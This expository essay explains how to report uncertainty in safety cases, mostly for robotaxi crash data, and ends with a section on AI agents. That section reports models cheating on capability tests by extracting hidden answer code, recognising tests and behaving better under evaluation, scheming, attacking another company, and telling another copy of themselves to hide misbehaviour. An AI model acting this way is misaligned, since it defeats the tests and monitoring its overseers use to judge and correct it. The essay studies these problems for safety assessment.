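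### Hazards nobody listed

All of these methods need a list of conditions. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly. For unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO calls "Area 3", the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods, as Betschinske and colleagues report. The standard also suggests 16 methods of evaluating residual risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

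The standard is also unclear about what to count as a hazard. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behavior" but never defines that term. They propose starting from harm and deriving the other definitions from it. In their example, a car follows a truck too closely because the car's sensors can barely detect a sheet of ice on the truck's roof. Two developers could disagree about whether the hazard is the ice, the short distance or the collision, and would then report different numbers of unknown hazards. An author who reports such a number should say what counts as one hazard.

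Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards. Driverless cars operate in an open world, where unidentified hazards may matter a great deal. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman raises the concern that there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

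The number of kinds of dangerous surprise matters, as a comparison of two imaginary cities shows. In both, a car meets one such surprise every 100,000 miles on average, so the example fleet would have met about 200 in its 20 million miles.

| | City with few kinds of surprise | City with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
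| Different kinds met in 20 million miles | All 10, about 20 times each | About 198 |
| Surprises left if engineers fix every kind met | None | About 98% |

In the second city, engineers could investigate every incident, fix every fault and still leave the risk almost unchanged. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), also by Koopman, warns that a developer who only drives the vehicles and fixes the failures that occur may for this reason never reach acceptable safety. Nobody knows how closely real traffic resembles the second city, but a fleet's incident log provides some evidence. Repairs should help if most new incidents resemble earlier ones, but may not if most are unlike any before.

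A surprise can involve only familiar objects. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first case the car should stop and then go, and in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign. The training data probably include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, so a coverage table that counts each separately would show no gap.

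Koopman adds that retraining may not fix a known problem, citing a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Current robotaxis rely on remote staff when the software has low confidence. He considers this reasonable if done safely, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for. A safety case that relies on remote staff to handle unknown hazards therefore needs evidence of how often the cars need help but fail to request it.

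### Estimating how much is still unseen

It is possible to estimate how often new kinds of event will turn up without knowing what they are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them, the Good-Turing estimate is:

- probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

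If the example fleet has logged 500 hazardous encounters, and 15 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next hazardous encounter will be of a new kind is 15 / 500, or 3%. This is because if we set aside one of the 500 encounters at random, its kind will be missing from the other 499 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 15 in 500. So about 30 of the next 1,000 hazardous encounters should be of kinds absent from the first 500.

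The safety case's author should not present the 3% estimate as exact. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 / n. For 500 encounters, that means a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error here is probably smaller, because the worst case involves far more than 15 kinds seen only once.

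The bigger problem is deciding what counts as a kind. The figures below are invented, but they all describe the same 500 encounters.

| How the analyst defines a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road user | 2 | 0.4% |
| Type of road user, what they did, and type of junction | 15 | 3% |
| The same, plus light, weather and speed | 120 | 24% |
| Every recorded detail | 500 | 100% |

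Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in real data from motion sensors worn by two people. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then subdivided them by sensor tilt into 44 groups and by movement intensity into 78. Each subdivision put a larger share of the recordings into groups with few examples. Merging groups can hide thin coverage but not create it, so an estimate of that share based on broad groups is a lower bound.

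When another set of sensor recordings was divided into very fine groups, about 95% of the recordings fell into groups with fewer than five examples. A sample of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis code, gave almost the same figure. Pal and colleagues see the match as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. That seems too strong, because 275 admissions spread over many codes will leave few in each, and coarser or finer groups would have given a different percentage. They also weighted the groups by how often each appeared in the data, so the figures leave out groups that never appeared.

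For a safety case, two encounters should count as the same kind if handling one well is good reason to expect the car to handle the other. By this definition, 24% may be a better estimate than 3% for the example fleet, because darkness and rain affect its cameras. The author should choose the definition before counting, and also publish the estimates for one broader and one finer definition.

Software testers have used the method similarly since Böhme proposed in *STADS* (2018) that testing discovers new behaviour much as an ecologist discovers species. If no test has yet exposed an error, the first error would be a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. This bound is rather loose for a fleet. With 500 encounters and no failures, it would be 3%, while the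 rule of three gives 0.6%. Good-Turing is more useful for estimating how much novelty to expect than how often the car will fail.

An estimate of the probability of encountering something new cannot identify which hazards are missing or how severe they are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results of this type apply only to the total probability of everything unseen. A 3% chance of encountering something new could come mostly from odd but harmless delivery robots, or it could include a child on a sledge.

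The estimate from the city log assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix of driving as the last 500, so it doesn't apply to freeways. The operator would have to start a separate count there. If 20 of the first 50 hazardous freeway encounters were each of a kind seen only once, the estimated chance that the next would be of a new kind would be 40%, and the safety case should report that figure separately from the 3% for city streets.

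## Checking that the metrics measure safety

An operator can count an event accurately, in every condition its cars will meet, and still learn little about safety. Suppose the example fleet's cars braked hard half as often this year as last year. The operator couldn't tell from the count alone whether the cars had become better at anticipating trouble or had stopped braking for things they should brake for.

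For each metric, the author should write down the claim in the safety case, what the operator counted, and what must be true for the count to support the claim. For example, an operator that infers a lower risk of injury from a drop in hard braking assumes that the two fall together. The author should record that assumption in the doubt register.

### Five mismatches between metric and claim

Lin and colleagues, who warned against using compliance records to compare systems, list five ways a metric can fail to match a claim. The example fleet's metrics could fail in all five ways.

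| Mismatch | What goes wrong | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event is a poor stand-in for the quality claimed | Injury crashes stand in for deaths |
| Exposure | The count lacks a suitable denominator | The mileage includes trips with nobody on board to be hurt |
| Domain | The evidence and the claim cover different conditions | City miles stand in for freeway miles |
| Capture | The way people log events affects the count | Five crash records lack the injury status |
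| Governance | The party that holds the data also chooses the comparison | The operator picks the benchmark |

The proposed remedy is an "evaluation contract", which settles each of these points before anyone treats operating data as evidence. The evaluator works out what data the claim requires, instead of starting from whatever data exist. Under the proposal, developers would do this before deployment, because mileage by weather, for example, may be impossible to reconstruct if the cars never logged it.

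The contract is a conceptual proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tested on any data. They leave turning it into protocols and audits to future work. There is no evidence yet that evaluators who use it reach better conclusions, but it works as a checklist.

### Disengagements

For years, the best-known public figures on driverless cars came from California's disengagement reports. Companies testing on the state's public roads reported their test mileage and each disengagement, when a test driver took over from the software or the software gave up control. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a rate that looks like a measure of how good the software is.

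A lower takeover rate shows that a company's cars are safer only if test drivers at every company take over for the same reasons, on equally difficult roads. Suppose two companies use identical software. One tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 200 times in 100,000 miles. The other tests in quiet suburbs and tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over 10 times in the same distance. The second company's takeover rate is one-twentieth of the first's, although its cars are no better and its testing policy is probably more dangerous.

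Lin and colleagues point out that the reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. A company could therefore do its most difficult testing where it did not have to report the results. California's Department of Motor Vehicles never meant the reports to rank companies. In 2026 the state adopted new rules that expand safety reporting beyond disengagements, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

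The metric is even less informative for a fleet without drivers. The example fleet could truthfully report no takeovers by a test driver in 20 million driverless miles, because its cars had no test drivers. Disengagements are still useful to engineers, who can replay each one in a simulator to see what the car would have done. This helps them find faults, but the number they find depends on how hard they look.

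### Matching a human benchmark

A comparison with human drivers is closer to what most people mean by safety. It requires a benchmark for the same places, road types and crash severity.

Crash rates vary within a city, so the human benchmark should reflect where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 3.4. If the fleet's rate is 2.0, it is 25% higher than the human city average but 41% lower than the matched benchmark.

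Waymo makes this kind of adjustment by taking police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and weighting each area by how much its own cars drive there. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot match the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

The human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an operator divides its own crashed vehicles by its own miles. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives American totals for 2022 that work out at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is. For the example fleet, the benchmark of 2.0 is fair only if it counts crashed vehicles. If it counts crashes, and each involves 1.8 vehicles on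 average, the fair benchmark is 3.6.

Crash severity is hard to compare between automated vehicles and human drivers. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle needed a tow. This is reasonable for human drivers, but an operator may tow a robotaxi that has a broken sensor and little other damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in federal reports in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When any tow counted as serious, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. No serious reversing crashes remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

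The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) collects these requirements. It was published in 2025 by Scanlon and colleagues, including researchers from Waymo and from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It recommends that studies match outcomes and exposure, account for geography, road type and operating conditions, and report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000.

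### What the comparisons found

Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human benchmarks. One covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The other covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Its largest reduction was in collisions at intersections.

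Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The three IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

| Source and outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
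|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |

The counts in the Waymo rows are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that the company publishes. The ranges in those rows are Poisson ranges, like those for the example fleet, and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

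The human rate is the larger uncertainty. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for crashes that human drivers don't report, but without it the benchmark is still about 4.6. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while the rate from Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and about 76% by the other. A reader couldn't tell from either 95% range that the two methods differ this much.

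Still, both methods show far fewer injury crashes, and their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Waymo's cars seem very likely to have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets. The results do not extend to other companies, which publish little or no mileage data, or to freeways, which both comparisons leave out.

Some outcomes remain too rare to judge. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's longer record has since narrowed that range, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected. The comparison for deaths is still uncertain, and Waymo does not report them separately because it considers the mileage too small.

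In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman said the cars would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew whether they had fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Fewer miles may be enough if the cars are much safer. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 6 over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. At most three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, since only three were serious, unless another was missed because a police report is missing. Drivers with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time, so this record isn't enough to tell whether Waymo's rate is lower. If Waymo had one fatal crash or none, the chance of human drivers doing as well would be below 2%.

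### Criticism and replies

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the transport writer David Zipper (2026) disputes the general conclusion. He argues that even if the technology proves less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent deaths, and he objects that automated cars make mistakes that people would not, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often these mistakes happen compared with the human mistakes the cars avoid. This reply seems right for injuries, since a crash counts whatever caused it. It is weaker for deaths, because a rare kind of mistake could account for much of the expected total without having appeared in the record yet.

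A more technical objection is that robotaxis often drive empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk. Jang tried to measure the effect in a sample of 167 driverless crashes, of which 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car carried passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and speed.

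Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes in which an airbag deployed is also 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result. But an operator that wants to claim its passengers are safer needs mileage for occupied cars, which Waymo does not publish.

Critics can also ask why a machine should get credit for beating an average that includes drunk drivers. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on existing traffic, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober drivers alone. It points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims for its cars with those for recent car models over about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This only partly answers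 the objection, because some drivers of recent models are drunk too. The claim would be clearer if it named the comparison, as in "safer than the average driver on these streets".

Waymo publishes the identifier of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check how it classified them. Outsiders still depend on the company for the mileage, as Teoh and colleagues did. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

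### Near misses and hard braking

Injuries are rare enough that an operator may wait months to learn that a new software release is worse. Near misses and hard braking are much more common. Engineers call them leading indicators because they hope a change in them will come before a change in injuries.

Under the safety standard UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case, with thresholds that show when a claim may no longer hold. For example, the indicator for a claim that the cars give cyclists enough room might be the share of passes closer than three feet. If that share exceeds its threshold, the claim may be false even if no cyclist has been hurt.

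According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo bases its acceptance criteria on indicators from different points in the causal chain that leads to harm. Because its safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, the choice of indicators also has to account for remote assistance and roadside support.

An indicator can serve this purpose without predicting how many people will be injured. But an author who claims that injuries will fall because hard braking has fallen needs evidence that the two rise and fall together. Places or periods with more hard braking should have more injury crashes per mile, and the relationship should hold when the software changes. The operator should define hard braking before looking at the crashes, as with the conditions in a coverage table.

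The example fleet has too few crashes for this test. Suppose a new release halves hard braking and has 6 injury crashes in its first 20 million miles, compared with 12 for the old release over the same distance. Crashes have also halved, as they would if hard braking were a perfect indicator. But if the two releases were equally safe, a split of 18 crashes at least this uneven would still happen about 24% of the time. Operators could pool their data to get more crashes, but only if they all defined hard braking the same way.

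Evidence from human drivers may not apply to robotaxis. A person may brake hard because they were looking at a phone, while a robotaxi may do so because it mistook steam for a wall. Hard braking by a robotaxi might be a sign of caution, or it might cause rear-end collisions.

Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision, is one of the best predictors of injury in collisions between vehicles. Waymo reports that in 41% of its crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. This suggests that many of the crashes were trivial, but it doesn't show that they were milder than human drivers' crashes, because there is no reliable human figure for comparison.

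### Simulated crashes

A simulator can produce more crashes in a week than a fleet has in a year. The value of those crashes as evidence about real driving depends on how well the simulator reproduces the sensors, the car and the other road users.

*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes and found 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. The paper reports that this is about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver and presents the results as confirmation that the simulator can estimate crash rates.

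Showing that the simulated crash rate is right would require comparing it with the same software's crash rate on real roads. The simulator gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test left out every crash that begins with a camera missing something. This would make the simulated rate too low. If the simulated drivers were less forgiving than real ones, the rate would be too high. Nobody can tell from the rate alone which error is larger.

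An operator with a fleet on the road can replay recorded encounters and check whether the simulated car brakes when the real one did. It can also use the simulator to predict the next month's driving, write the prediction down, and compare it with what happens. The report should give the results for each condition, as in these invented results for the example fleet.

| Condition | Hard braking per 1,000 miles, predicted | Hard braking per 1,000 miles, observed |
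|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Night, dry | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Night, rain | 5.0 | 9.1 |

The overall averages would look close because wet nights are only 2% of the driving. The last row shows that the simulator is missing something about rain at night, where the fleet most needs extra evidence. An author should not use the simulator to support the claim about wet nights until engineers have found out what it is missing.

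A simulator that matches the fleet on hard braking may still be wrong about injuries, and the crash record is only a weak check. The fleet's range is 0.31 to 1.05 injury crashes per million miles, so predictions of 0.35 and 1.0 would both fall within it, even though one is almost three times the other.

Simulation results also depend on which scenarios are chosen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths human drivers cause, but it cannot show how many new deaths the software might cause, because the sample included only crashes that human drivers had already had.

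### Estimating deaths from injuries

The example fleet has had no deaths, so its operator may want to estimate the death rate from the injury rate. The human benchmarks are 1.2 deaths and 200 injury crashes per 100 million miles, or 0.6 deaths for every 100 injury crashes. The fleet has 60 injury crashes per 100 million miles. If the same ratio applied, it would have 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles, 70% fewer than human drivers.

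The assumed ratio is the only reason this looks much more informative than the upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles that follows from the fleet's death-free record.

| Deaths per 100 injury crashes | Implied deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the human benchmark of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 90% lower |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 70% lower |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 25% lower |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | The same |
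| 4.0 | 2.40 | Twice as high |

The fleet's own record barely limits the ratio of deaths to injury crashes. With no deaths in 12 injury crashes, the true ratio could be as high as 22 deaths per 100 injury crashes, at 95% confidence. Applying the same calculation to the range for the injury rate gives 0.19 to 0.63 deaths per 100 million miles. This range understates the margin of error because it leaves out the uncertainty in the ratio, which is the main source of error.

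The ratio also varies among human drivers. In the police records that Teoh and colleagues used, 1.5% of injury or fatal crash involvements were fatal (4,895 of about 335,000). That is more than twice the example's figure, although it counts fatal crashes rather than deaths.

An automated fleet's ratio could well be lower than the human one. Waymo notes that its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. Its record partly supports this. About 5.7% of the injury crashes in its human benchmark were serious or fatal. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about 10 serious or fatal ones, but there were 3.

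The difference in severity is consistent with the types of crash. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The finding about turns is less certain because a language model sorted the crashes by type, and that category can't be checked directly against federal records. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was also much more often the one in front.

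But the ratio could also be higher, particularly for a less mature system. A human driver who sees a pedestrian late usually brakes a little before the impact, while a car that never detects the pedestrian may not brake at all. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably making her injuries worse. Few human drivers would keep going with someone under the car. A fault like this could make a survivable crash fatal without adding to the count of injury crashes.

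The example safety case can include the estimate of about 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles, provided the same sentence includes the assumption that the fleet's injury crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers. It would be sensible to add that the fleet's advantage over human drivers disappears at a ratio of 2%. The estimate should not cover freeways, where higher speeds would probably make each injury crash more deadly.

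### When a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Waymo already cites its own crash comparisons in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. An operator whose permits or bonuses depend on a crash rate has a reason to lower it by whatever means are easiest.

Suppose the example fleet sends its empty cars on long, quiet routes between trips. This adds 5 million easy miles and one more injury crash. The injury crash rate falls from 0.60 to 0.52 per million miles, although the cars are no better. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a manager looking for ways to improve the figure may find that the quiet routes help. A reviewer can catch the problem by asking for the rate in each condition and the share of miles with passengers.

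The definition of the metric can change too. Between its September and October 2024 releases, Waymo changed how it decided whether a crash had a reported injury. Waymo (2025) later disclosed in its release notes that one column of the downloadable data had kept the old definition, and so marked eight crashes as having no injury when the new definition counted them as injury crashes. The mistake did not affect the published rates, which already used the new definition. But it shows that a change in definition can move crashes in or out of the injury count without any new information about the cars.

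Operators can also change which outcomes they feature. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its website on the most severe outcomes. This is reasonable because severe crashes matter more and people are more likely to report them. The company still offers the comparisons for minor crashes as downloads, so readers can check whether the results it removed from the page were less favourable.

Whenever a definition changes, the author should apply the old and new versions to the same period and publish both results. If the example fleet's last report left out the five crashes with unknown injuries and the next one includes them, the rate for the same 20 million miles rises from 0.60 to 0.85. A reader who sees only the new figure might think the cars had become more dangerous. The reverse change would make the cars appear about 30% safer.

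## Reporting uncertainty about general-purpose AI agents

AI agents run on language models, and the same model may repair a bank's software and book someone's holiday. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier models, the most capable models, should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. By November 2026 one large developer, OpenAI, had adopted the idea, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

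Coverage, data quality and metric validity matter as much for an agent as for a robotaxi. But the example fleet's operator could at least divide its crashes by its miles and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. An agent's developer has trouble both calculating a similar rate and finding a human rate to compare it with.

### Choosing what to count

There is no agreed unit of exposure for agents, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each take ten unauthorised harmful actions, one over a million two-minute tasks and the other over 100,000 two-hour tasks. The first agent has the lower rate of harmful actions per task but the higher rate per hour.

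| | Agent with short tasks | Agent with long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of work | 33,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions per million tasks | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 hours | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The second agent's risk is ten times as high per task but one-sixth as high per hour. Risk per hour seems the better measure if the risk builds up as the agent works, and risk per task seems better if it comes mostly from misreading the instructions at the start. An author who doesn't know which is true should report both rates.

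There is no human benchmark either, because nobody counts how often office workers delete the wrong folder or use a password they had no right to, the way police record car crashes. The best-known comparison between agents and people measures ability instead. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A longer horizon means the agent is more capable, which could make it more dangerous or simply more useful.

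Models also change too quickly to build up a long record. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 sixty days later. By the rule of three, a model must complete 3 million tasks without serious harm to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in a million ends in such harm. A popular model could complete that many in sixty days, at 50,000 a day, but someone would have to check them all for harm. If a catastrophe must never happen even once, no practical amount of use would be enough to show that it won't.

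Developers therefore carry evidence over from older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, refers to an earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5. In that assessment, Anthropic judged the alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, to be very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Carrying evidence over in this way is like pooling a fleet's miles across software releases, and it needs the same justification. The main reason for doubt, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

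### One test with three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

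| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

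The estimates are uncertain partly because METR has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half its tasks, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails, and for the strongest models those take a skilled person days or weeks. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier and weaker model, METR could still report a usable estimate of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

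The remaining problem is metric validity. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the claim is that the agent reliably does honest work. If the claim is that the agent lacks a dangerous ability, this is the least cautious of the three rules, because an agent that breaks into hidden files gets no credit for a skill it has demonstrated. Counting every exploit as success overstates the agent's ability, because finding the answer to a six-week project in a badly protected file doesn't show that the agent could have done the project.

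The usual rule also depends on METR noticing the cheating. An exploit that nobody detects counts as a success and lengthens the measured horizon. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester with the same tasks might get a different result.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence here because the test was supposed to detect a model that had jumped ahead of the trend. A safety case that uses METR's conclusion should cite these grounds and not the 11.3-hour figure.

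### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a robotaxi, which drives the same way whether or not it is being inspected, a language model may notice that its task looks artificial and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. METR saw substantial signs of it in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment.

The effect on a failure rate is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let r be how often the model misbehaves when it thinks the task is real, and a the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in a test that it recognises, then:

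- measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, the rule of three applies only to the tests it did not recognise as tests, because those it recognised are uninformative.

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper limit on r, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Half | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If an agent recognizes some tests as tests, the tester can compensate by running more of the same kind, but an agent that recognizes 90% of them makes ten times as many necessary for the same result.

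The formula also shows how a model's awareness of being tested could make a safety measure look better than it is. Deliberative alignment teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which this method reduced scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of the model's own, from over 10% to under 1%. If training had only taught the model to recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in them, the measured rate would still have fallen from 10% to 1%, with no change in real use. The two figures alone can't rule this out, so an author who cites such a drop should report how often the model recognised the tests before and after training.

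It is hard to measure evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. One method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, so the count is a lower bound. The Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

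The direction of the error is also uncertain. If a model treats a test as having no real consequences, it may take risks that it would avoid in real use, and the measured rate would then be too high.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model is trustworthy, and a trustworthy model always passes the tests. If an untrustworthy model passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 99.4%. If an untrustworthy model has learned to evade detection and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises confidence only to 90.5%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the safety case needs separate evidence about whether an untrustworthy model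 would have failed.

METR says that nobody can establish this in a traditional test before deployment, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What the incident records leave out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models were also involved in incidents during cybersecurity tests that year. For a safety case, these incidents raise the question of how complete the earlier records were.

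METR's reassurance about OpenAI dates from 26 June, the month before the attack. It rested partly on the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" and on incidents that OpenAI had shared, so METR could not consider incidents that OpenAI had missed or not shared. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the attack, and in November it said the monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments in which models use tools. Incident counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

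Agents can also tamper with the evidence. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide signs of misbehaviour. The example fleet's insurance check assumes that crashes go unrecorded by accident. When an agent hides its mistakes, the worst incidents may be the most likely to go unrecorded, and comparing the records with a second list helps only if the agent couldn't alter that list too. OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for records of agents' actions, so that nobody can edit them later.

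Developers also have to decide what counts as an incident. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants them to count an attempt at misbehaviour even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right for estimating how the model would behave with weaker safeguards. To support a claim about harm to outsiders, developers need to report successful attempts separately.

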